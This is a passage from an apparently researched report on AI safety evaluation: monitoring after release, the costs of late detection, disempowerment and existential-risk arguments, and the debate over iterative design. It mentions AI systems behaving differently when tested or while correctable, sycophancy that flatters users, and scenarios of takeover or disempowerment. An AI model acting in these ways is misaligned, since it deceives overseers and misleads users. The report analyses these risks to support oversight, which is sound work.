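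Because most people supply few ratings, the share of people for whom a check can be valid falls quickly as the model's rank, k, rises. With figures that match a well-known dataset of book ratings, that share is at most 59% at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. In a standard set of 100,000 film ratings, a check of a rank-60 model could be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers. Collecting more data in the same way mostly adds ratings from people who already supply many.

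The theorem treats every table that fits the ratings as equally likely and requires accuracy on every pairing of person and film, including films the person would never consider. Developers often know that some tables are more likely than others, and they often don't need accuracy on every pairing. Checks also remain valid for the kinds of cases the data represent. Nickel proposes deliberately collecting data on the people and items with too few connections, possibly with those people helping to decide what to collect. For AI safety, this means that even a billion logged conversations may provide little information about people who rarely appear in the logs.

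### Claims about society as a whole

Schwartz and colleagues use the term "third-order effects" for broad changes that result from AI's role in society. They list four kinds of evaluation, and only programme evaluation, which studies real-world results, covers these effects. Two arguments about existential risk concern changes of this kind.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and economies, states and cultures have less reason to serve people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example,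 depends less on its citizens. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to protect their influence in the others, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The evidence is strongest for the starting point, that the economy depends on people now. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. The claim that AI will replace people in almost all of this work is a forecast. The claims that institutions would then neglect people, and that the effects would reinforce one another across society, rest on arguments from incentives and history. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the reinforcement would be.

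*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust, gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. There is evidence for many of the individual harms, but the claim that they combine and pass a critical threshold is open to argument. Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating such thresholds to other work, so the hypothesis doesn't yet include a way to measure how close society is to one.

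Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In the past, people who felt threatened by a technology have organised, fought over it and changed its course, and Jedlička thinks a slide into catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to displace those who resist. Neither side has measured whether resistance or competition is stronger.

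Another objection is that people could live on their investments, or on taxes that governments collect from AI. A defender of the theory replies, in a forum comment headed *Also very rough response*, that it would be difficult for everyone to own a share of the whole economy through index funds. The defender adds that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require AI systems to disobey their developers. If so, every system could pass its own safety tests while disempowerment continued.

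Matthew Barnett disputes whether the loss of control would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that aristocrats lost power through the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. Kulveit and colleagues would count the loss of control as enormous even if living standards never fell. No trial could settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

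The economic part of the theory is easier to check. If AI took over most paid work and labour's share of income still stayed near 60%, the theory would have failed at an early step. If the share fell to 30% while household incomes held up, that would fit what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but steadily lose influence over the economy. We still wouldn't know whether they could use votes and property to change course, and we would have no economy without AI for comparison.

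## Monitoring after release and the cost of finding harm late

A company that misses a harm before release can still find it afterwards. The damage done in the meantime depends on how soon someone notices the harm and the company acts. Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem, because trials often miss rare side effects.

### How drug monitoring works

In a spontaneous report, a doctor, pharmacist, patient or manufacturer tells the regulator about an illness that followed the use of a drug. The sender doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark were the first countries to collect these reports, starting in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. Spontaneous reports are still the main way of monitoring new drugs.

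Regulators search the reports for signals, meaning possible links between a drug and an illness that deserve investigation. One common method compares proportions. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, which is 2%, while 0.5% of reports about other drugs do. The ratio of four is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't measure risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug. The ratio can also rise because a news story has prompted doctors to report liver failure.

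A registry supplies the missing number by enrolling as many as possible of the people who take a drug and following them whether or not they fall ill. If 12 of 6,000 patients have liver failure within a year, the rate is 0.2%, and researchers can compare it with the rate in similar patients who take something else. Regulators can also search existing medical records, as the FDA does through a network called Sentinel. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, such records and post-approval trials have revealed many safety problems, some of which led to a drug's withdrawal.

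Most drug reactions are never spontaneously reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of all reactions, and 95% of serious ones, went unreported, according to *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*. Doctors may not recognise an illness as a drug reaction, or may think it too minor or too familiar to report. Even dramatic reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

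### What corresponds to it in AI

User complaints are the closest thing AI has to spontaneous reports, and they have the same weakness. Incident databases are public archives of harms involving AI. Their editors compile them mostly from news stories, so a case usually has to interest a journalist before it gets in.

Usage analysis, such as OpenAI's automated review of about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic, is more like searching medical records. The company knows how many conversations it has looked at, so it can calculate a rate, which a regulator can't do from spontaneous reports. But it sees only the conversation. If a user follows bad advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital, usually nobody links the hospital's record of the illness to the company's record of the advice. A registry of users who had agreed to regular follow-up could link them, but AI companies have nothing comparable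 in routine use.

Audits are tests of a released system, often by outsiders. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* sorts auditors by what they can see. A company's own staff can inspect the training data and the model's internals. Regulators and hired auditors get partial or sometimes full access, while independent researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used only inputs and outputs, running conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with various vulnerabilities and intentions.

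That audit tested the models through the API that software developers use, not the apps that the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores from one are a poor guide to the other. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) points out that companies also change their systems between official versions without telling anyone. An outside audit is therefore good evidence about the tested system in the week of the test, and weaker evidence as time passes.

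Auditors also need to agree on the standard beforehand. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across races, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more data from the courts wouldn't have settled the argument.

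### What a delay costs

Suppose 5% of the people whom a system harms report it, which is close to the rate for drug reactions, and the company raises an alarm after ten reports. By then the system has harmed about 200 people, though by chance the number could easily be as low as 100 or as high as 340. If the total doubles every two weeks and the company takes eight weeks to confirm the problem and remove its cause, it doubles four more times and reaches 3,200.

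In general, the total is

(k/r) × 2^(T/d)

where k is the number of reports that triggers the alarm, r is the share of cases that people report, T is the response time and d is the doubling time.

| Change | Cases at the alarm | Cases when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3,200 |
| People report 10% of cases instead of 5% | 100 | 1,600 |
| Alarm after 5 reports instead of 10 | 100 | 1,600 |
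| Both of these | 50 | 800 |
| Response in 4 weeks instead of 8 | 200 | 800 |
| Response in 1 week | 200 | about 280 |

In this example, halving the response time reduces the total number of cases as much as doubling the reporting rate and halving the threshold together. To match a one-week response through better reporting alone, the company would need reports of about 57% of cases. If people reported every case, the alarm would come after ten cases and the total would be 160 even with an eight-week response, but no reporting system for drugs captures close to every case.

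A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which the table does not show. Suppose the company gets an average of three reports a month that are unrelated to its system. A threshold of ten reports in a month would produce a false alarm about once every 900 months, and a threshold of five would produce one a little less than once every five months. Staff who investigate a false alarm every few months may well become slower to respond to a real one.

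The ranking changes when the harm grows slowly. If cases double every six months, the original arrangements lead to about 250 cases. Halving the response time lowers that only to about 220, while doubling the reporting rate lowers it to about 125. Halving the response time is the better choice only if the response takes more than twice as long as cases take to double.

OpenAI, for example, quickly detected that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. A harm that doubles every two weeks grows by only about 16% in three days.

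### Harm that leaves nothing to report

The program that corrects pupils' essays might make each year's pupils slightly worse at planning an essay than the previous year's. Teachers would have no particular event to report, so r in the formula would be close to zero. The alarm would then never sound, and the company's speed of response would make no difference.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its collection of 1,331 incidents involving children. Growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, seldom produces a separate event, so such harms are probably more common than the collection suggests. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, excludes the effects of AI on education and human relationships for the same reason, but calls them worthy of analysis. The accounts in the 2026 collection also all came from journalists, litigants,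 regulators or platforms, and none came from a child.

Even when a slow harm ends in a definite event, somebody has to connect the event to the system. Thalidomide caused limb malformations that were otherwise very rare, so a doctor who saw several had good reason to suspect a common cause. Suppose that 8% of a chatbot's ten million users would become depressed in a given year anyway, and that the chatbot raises this to 8.2%. No doctor could tell the 20,000 people it made ill from the 800,000 who would have become depressed without it, and a complaint form would collect reports from both groups.

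*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital program that schedules operating rooms. Patients never see the program, but it could change how soon they get urgent surgery. The change might appear in the hospital's quality reports, yet staff may never trace it to the program because nobody has to evaluate such software.

People also blame AI systems for harm they did not cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Only two were classified as deaths. Both involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report's text indicated that the monitor had contributed. In another case, a heart scan came back clear for a patient who needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an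 injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

Some faults can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. One healthy patient doesn't show that the device is wrong, since a correct estimate of 80% means that 20% of such patients are expected to be healthy. If only 30 of the 100 have the disease, the device is badly wrong, but no doctor treating one patient at a time would have anything to report.

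To find such faults, somebody has to compare groups of cases over time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose two kinds of statistical test. The first checks whether the patients have changed since the device was approved, and it needs no diagnoses. The second checks whether the device's performance has fallen by more than a set amount. It can be slow because it needs confirmed diagnoses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a hospital needs about 680 confirmed diagnoses from before the change and 680 from after it. If it can confirm 20 a week, collecting the second set takes 34 weeks. Testing every week for an earlier warning brings back the problem of false alarms, so Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that correct for repeated testing.

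### How much monitoring exists

The usual evidence that AI is doing more harm is a count of incidents. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Hoffmann reports that the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive, had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025.

These counts are tiny compared with the number of people who use AI, and the trend is hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how often people report that harm. The count rose 55%, from 233 to 362. If the use of AI doubled in the same year and reporting habits stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use doubled but journalists grew tired of the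 subject and covered a smaller share of cases, harm per use may have risen.

A database entry can also represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which they estimated covered two cases, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Three of the 2025 entries summarised many cases at once, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase may therefore come from what organisations chose to publish that year.

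Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing the trends. If harm is growing faster than use, the problem needs urgent attention, but if use is growing faster, existing safeguards may be working. When the data can't support even a rough estimate, they recommend saying so rather than assuming there is no harm.

News coverage skews the databases in other ways. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world, so a small firm may have a clean record only because no reporter covered it.

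Companies seem to find few of the publicly known incidents themselves. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed the rest. Some form of recall, suspension or removal followed in 57.5% of cases, mostly in reaction to harm that had occurred. Companies probably detect more than 5% of all incidents, because a fault that a company finds and fixes quietly never reaches the database.

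Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the monitoring standard in EU law, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they used the method of detection as one of the signs that a company had met the standard. Some of the difference therefore results from how they scored the incidents, which makes it weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it seems.

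Medical devices have more paperwork to study. Williams and Scurrell state that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release, and they cite Dolin and colleagues. Dolin and colleagues took the figure from a review of the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. In that review, 62 summaries, or 9%, contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale. The study became a "plan" in the retelling. The original figure is also about what the public summaries contain, and a manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning it there. (Williams and Scurrell cite a separate survey in which 9% of small firms monitored the AI systems they were running, so the two figures are easy to confuse.)

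Newer figures are no more encouraging. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, looked for evidence of traceability, a broad category that includes logging and continuous evaluation, in FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. They found it in 43 of 519 summaries, or 8.3%, but they had already excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence of any kind. With those included, the share is about 4%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that only three of the AI devices cleared by December 2025 had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

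*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how long detection takes. By August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices studied, a median of 458 days after approval. Ren and colleagues looked for earlier warnings in the FDA's database of device reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 826 of the devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. The search may have missed some reports because it matched devices by name. Even so, a lack of reports was clearly not good evidence that a device had no fault.

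### What the law requires

In the United States, the rules for medical devices are the most settled. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Babic and colleagues explain that manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five if the danger to the public calls for immediate action. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. For high-risk devices, the FDA can also require studies after approval, according to *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025). None of these requirements would identify the device that gives everybody an 80% chance of disease unless somebody connected it with a particular injury.

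The rules also don't apply to most chatbots. Angus and colleagues point out that companies can often avoid the reporting duties by labeling a health app as a low-risk wellness product. By May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, although many people were using general-purpose ones for support.

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models and for systems. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies may use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code adds monitoring after release.

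Articles 72 and 73 require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its use and to report serious incidents to national authorities. Williams and Scurrell give August 2026, the date in the original Act, as the start of the high-risk duties. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers should therefore check the current timetable before assuming that either article already applies to them.

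Mengesha and colleagues criticise the Act because its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious, it doesn't specify how to analyse the monitoring data, and it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the incident reports. California's law on frontier AI is narrower, since it covers only a handful of developers and only incidents such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control. New York's equivalent applies from 2027.

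### What can be undone

The delay example counts cases but leaves out what happens to the people afterwards. If 3,200 customers got a wrong delivery date, the company can send them corrections. If 3,200 patients got a wrong dose, some may recover fully, but others may have lasting damage or be dead. A company should therefore pay for much faster detection of wrong doses, even if both errors are equally common.

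A model that runs on its developer's servers is easy to withdraw, because the developer can restore the previous version for everyone at once. That stops new harm from the update, but it doesn't reverse decisions users have already made on the model's advice or remove the model's text from websites, where it may end up in the training data of later models. Users who have grown attached to the withdrawn version may also be distressed to lose it, as some participants were when Kirk and colleagues' experiment ended.

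Developers have less control after releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer's help. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't delete the old copies, and people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep them. In the delay formula, the response time for those copies has no upper limit, so the developer can no longer limit harm by shortening it, which was the most effective option. A staged release that leaves the weights until last keeps that option available for longer.

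Lost skills fall somewhere in between. An experienced programmer who has let an assistant do the difficult parts for a year can probably get most of her ability back with practice. A pupil who never learned to plan an essay has no earlier skill to recover and has to learn it later, when the school has moved on to other things. Williams and Scurrell suspect that handing work to AI does the most harm while a person is still learning the skill. They present this as a hypothesis because the existing research is on adults.

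Whether harm can be reversed also depends on records. A lender that discovers a fault in its scoring program can reconsider every applicant it wrongly rejected only if it has kept their applications and the version of the program that scored them. Keeping those records costs little compared with the harm they could help repair. No records can undo a death, so faster detection can help only the people whom the system hasn't yet harmed.

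### The comparison with persistent chemicals

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put into raincoats, food packaging and many other products. PFAS break down extremely slowly and ended up in water supplies and people's blood. By the time public research linked them to cancer, weaker responses to vaccines and reproductive problems, they were almost everywhere.

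The comparison fits some harms from AI well because small exposures may add up, not everyone exposed comes to harm, and it may be impossible to tell whom the exposure hurt. The essay's example is a program that ranks certain job candidates slightly lower every time. Over a long series of rankings, this can damage someone's career as much as an outright rejection, which is easy to see, yet nobody may notice it.

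Regulators of chemicals and radiation have also had to estimate the effects of small doses from evidence about large ones, and their estimates depend heavily on what they assume. Suppose that a chatbot harms 2% of the people who use it for five hours a day, and that another ten million use it for 15 minutes a day. If the risk is proportional to use, it harms 0.1% of the light users, or 10,000 people. If there is no risk below an hour a day, it harms none of them. Data on the heavy users fit both assumptions equally well. The essay recommends keeping the scientific estimate separate from the decision about how much risk to accept, so that nobody can present a commercial or political choice as a scientific finding.

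In other respects, AI is unlike a chemical. The essay points out that the physics of radiation doesn't change, whereas a small adjustment to a model can make it much safer or more dangerous. Evidence about last year's chatbot may therefore not apply to this year's, but a company can also fix a chatbot, which it can't do with a molecule. Limits on what a chatbot may write raise questions about free expression that limits on a solvent don't. PFAS stay in the water after the factory closes. Released model weights are similar, but a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers.

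The comparison also can't show how likely a hidden harm is. People remember PFAS and asbestos because they turned out to be dangerous, and a fair estimate would have to include all the widely used substances that didn't.

The public learned late about the harms of PFAS partly because the chemical company DuPont suppressed evidence. According to the essay, DuPont's toxicologists found around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, and later found signs of links to birth defects and prostate cancer. Public research took decades to catch up. Longer tests wouldn't have helped the public if the company had kept those results secret too. AI companies are in a similar position. They hold most of the data on how people use their products, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires anyone to publish the incident reports that companies submit.

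## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A company eventually has to use incomplete evidence to decide whether to release a system. People who study AI disagree about whether it should lean toward releasing the system or holding it back, mostly because they disagree about how well mistakes can be corrected after release.

### The case for releasing, watching and fixing

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for learning from use. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to find and correct most problems. Electricity, for example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work around it.

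They also give examples of failures that developers missed in testing. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is information that arrives too late for a useful prediction. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", misbehaved in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Someone could have written a test for either fault, but they would have had to think of the fault first.

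The sepsis tool is a difficult example for anyone who favours releasing first, because hospitals were already using it on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why organisations are slow to adopt complex AI where mistakes can do serious harm. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how much developers could expand road driving in each round.

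Delay has drawbacks too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that limits on release also restrict people who would use a tool for good. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed unaided experts for years. Anyone can download them, and defenders used them to repair their own systems. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

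They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological weapons, that includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the buyer used AI.

OpenAI makes a related argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive in a single jump, and it held back its GPT-2 model with that in mind. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and argues that releasing each one helps it make the next one safe. It cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

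The best recent evidence for this approach is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). While a small number of staff were using a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group, but weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public and waiting for complaints.

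### The case against relying on it

John Wentworth makes the best-known argument on the other side in the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Wentworth argues that if the usual process of testing a design and fixing what goes wrong works for AI, humanity will probably survive AI. Wentworth concludes that most of the danger lies in cases where the process fails, and that people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on those cases.

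Testing for observed side effects can fail when people hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines a manager who rewards programmers for reducing error messages. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks training a model on human approval has a similar effect, because it rewards answers whose faults people don't notice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a mild real example, since users' ratings helped cause the problem and also made the model look good.

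People may also not know what to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone has an AI design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Other harms appear too slowly for an ordinary test to catch. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal what leaded petrol did to people. And some questions can't be settled by trial and error, such as whether voting for a certain candidate would help create the society a voter wants.

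Holden Karnofsky's essay on why AI safety is hard to measure adds four problems. Two arise because a system may behave differently when people are testing it or can still correct it. The third is that researchers can't study dangerous behaviour in models too weak to show it, which Karnofsky compares to studying human medicine using only mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, and by 2025 researchers had seen early forms of some of the behaviour he had in mind. The fourth is that AI may become far more capable than people, and safety methods that worked on earlier systems could then fail without anyone noticing.

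The usual reply is that relying on reasoning alone is worse. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) answers Wentworth by arguing that people have a poor record of solving problems this way, because errors accumulate in long arguments that nobody checks against the world. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

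*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that always does. Its author takes the possibility seriously but thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

### Where the two sides part

If each round of release and repair removes a share c of the serious faults that remain, the share left after n rounds is

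(1 − c)ⁿ

When c is a half, three rounds leave an eighth of the faults and 18 rounds leave about one in 260,000. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many rounds because adoption is slow. Wentworth argues that c may be close to zero for the faults that matter most, in which case extra rounds barely help. The formula also assumes that people can still make repairs after each round. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI spreads, how visible its harms are, and whether people can undo those harms.

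The evidence on how quickly AI has effects differs by the kind of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Those figures are old, but in their 2026 essay they still saw no sudden economic change, with average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, reached people through ChatGPT within days, and no company had to reorganise its work before the flattery could affect them. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

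Slow adoption is therefore a better reason for patience about hospital software than about chatbots or misuse. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Watching users works much better for sudden, recognisable failures than for gradual ones. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the visibility of harm from cars and from social media. People can usually trace a car crash to its cause, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media has done. AI has produced both kinds of case. OpenAI soon noticed the sycophantic update, and it caught its long-running model's failures during limited use. But the companion-chatbot trials were too short to show whether a year of use is harmful, and companies' own monitoring found few of the publicly known AI incidents.

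A developer can reverse the release of a model that runs only on its own servers by withdrawing it, but it can't withdraw other developers' models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models with freely available weights are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so withdrawing one model may only briefly keep a dangerous ability out of reach. They conclude that governments should use those months to build resilience, but admit that the US government has so far done little. Until it does more, their case for correcting mistakes afterwards is weaker than it would be if that resilience existed.

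Wentworth is most concerned about a harm so large that nobody could recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk of catastrophe from an AI that acts against its developers' intentions is speculative, meaning that it could be zero and research might show whether it is. A good record with ordinary faults doesn't settle whether the risk is real, because people survive ordinary faults and fix them.

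### Turning the conditions into a decision

When evidence is missing, it matters whether the default is to release a model or delay it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's account of gradual release tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a company that looked for fewer harms would have fewer reasons to delay.

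Srivastava (2026) proposes a different default in *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a method for recording evidence about an AI system and deciding what the system may do. It classifies each claim as supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If nobody monitors a possible route to harm, the absence of reports leaves the claim unresolved and never counts as evidence of safety. An unresolved claim doesn't mean the system is dangerous, but the company can't use the missing evidence as a reason to release it.

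To apply the six conditions for trusting a clean result, the company first writes down its claim, specifying which version, users and uses it covers, how long it applies, and what harm rate the company would accept. It then checks each condition the claim depends on. If one is unresolved, the company can collect more evidence, narrow the claim or limit the release.

| Condition | Evidence that meets it | What to record if it is unmet | Claim still allowed |
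|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is on the list | Hazard analysis, and open-ended reports that have stopped revealing new serious harms | Suspected harms without a test, and people whom the reports don't reach | Low rates of the harms tested |
| There are enough trials | An upper limit below a harm rate chosen before the test | The upper limit reached | A harm rate no higher than that limit |
| The harm appears in time | A test as long as the use it covers, including people who dropped out | The longest period measured | Safety for that period |
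| Release doesn't change what was tested | Several rounds of feedback with a loop gain clearly below 1, or a barrier that breaks the loop | How outputs return as inputs, and that the gain is unknown | Safety of this version before retraining |
| The harm falls on people observed | Comparisons of whole schools, firms or regions, or measurements of non-users | Groups that nobody observed | Safety for the users tested |
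| Someone can repair what was missed | A rehearsed withdrawal, good records, and harm that people recover from | What can't be undone, and how long withdrawal takes | A trial small enough that the worst plausible result is acceptable |

The last condition determines how strict to be about the others. An unresolved question about deaths should delay a release, but one about clumsy wording needn't. Under R-BED, a company can't fully release a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. It can run a restricted trial only if it has shown that a safeguard outside the model blocks the route to that harm. Limiting access to 5% of users isn't enough by itself, because those users would face the same danger as in a full release.

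Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 25 tests that force it to attempt a refund above its limit, no refund goes through. The true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 13.7%, by a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three. The company accepts at most 10%, so the claim is unresolved. The company then adds a check on its server that the model can't override, and an independent reviewer runs 60 forced attempts. None succeeds, which lowers the upper bound to 6%, low enough for a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests.

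A full release remains blocked, because the company also claims that no unauthorised refund will ever go through and has no evidence from realistic use. The permission ends after 30 days, or earlier if the model changes. Srivastava recommends recording which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on. A small change to the agent's instructions might then leave all the evidence valid, while a major change to the model would invalidate the result of the 60 tests.

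R-BED has serious limits. One independent researcher developed it, its only worked example is invented, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The method doesn't account for many small changes adding up to a large one, and nobody knows how much work the records would take. It can also require proof that something will never happen, which no finite number of tests can provide. The table above has the same weaknesses wherever it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a serious harm or an acceptable rate.

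### A transcription tool

The numbers in this case and the next two are invented. A company wants to claim that people who dictate messages with its tool will miss fewer than one serious error per 10,000 words. It asks 200 speakers, chosen to resemble its customers, to dictate 1,000 words each and correct the text before sending it. No serious error remains.

Errors cluster by speaker, so the 200,000 words give less evidence than the same number of independent words would. With a correlation of 0.005 between words from the same person, they count as about 33,000 independent words. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.9 errors per 10,000 words, which is just within the target.

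The other conditions are easy to meet. The harm is obvious and immediate, users check their own words, and an apology can nearly always repair any damage from a wrong message. The company can release the tool for messages. It should repeat the test after a major update, which takes little work because the company can replay the same recordings and have a new group of people correct the results.

A hospital still can't rely on this evidence for prescriptions. Limiting the tool to one ward would reduce the number of wrong doses but not the danger to each patient there. A better restriction is to have the software leave every drug name and dose blank for the doctor to fill in. The hospital could then use the tool for the rest of the note, after testing for other dangerous errors, such as a missing "not" in a description of allergies.

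### A companion chatbot with memory

A company wants to claim that its chatbot is safe for daily use over several years. It has tested the chatbot in 3,000 varied simulated conversations with people in crisis and found no harmful replies, which suggests that the rate of harmful replies in such conversations is no more than about one in 1,000. It has also run a 12-week randomised trial in which 7,500 adults used the chatbot and 7,500 did not. The trial found no difference in average well-being, with a margin of error of 0.03 standard deviations.

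If any loss built up at a constant rate, this result would rule out a loss of more than about 0.14 standard deviations in a year. But the loss might accelerate, so the claim about one year is unresolved and a claim about several years is even less certain. The average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users lost a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error.

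The chatbot remembered earlier conversations during the trial, so the trial covered 12 weeks of that feedback loop. It didn't cover retraining on users' ratings or effects on their friends and families. Nobody under 18 took part. Some users may be attached to the chatbot, so withdrawing it would also be harder than withdrawing a dictation tool.

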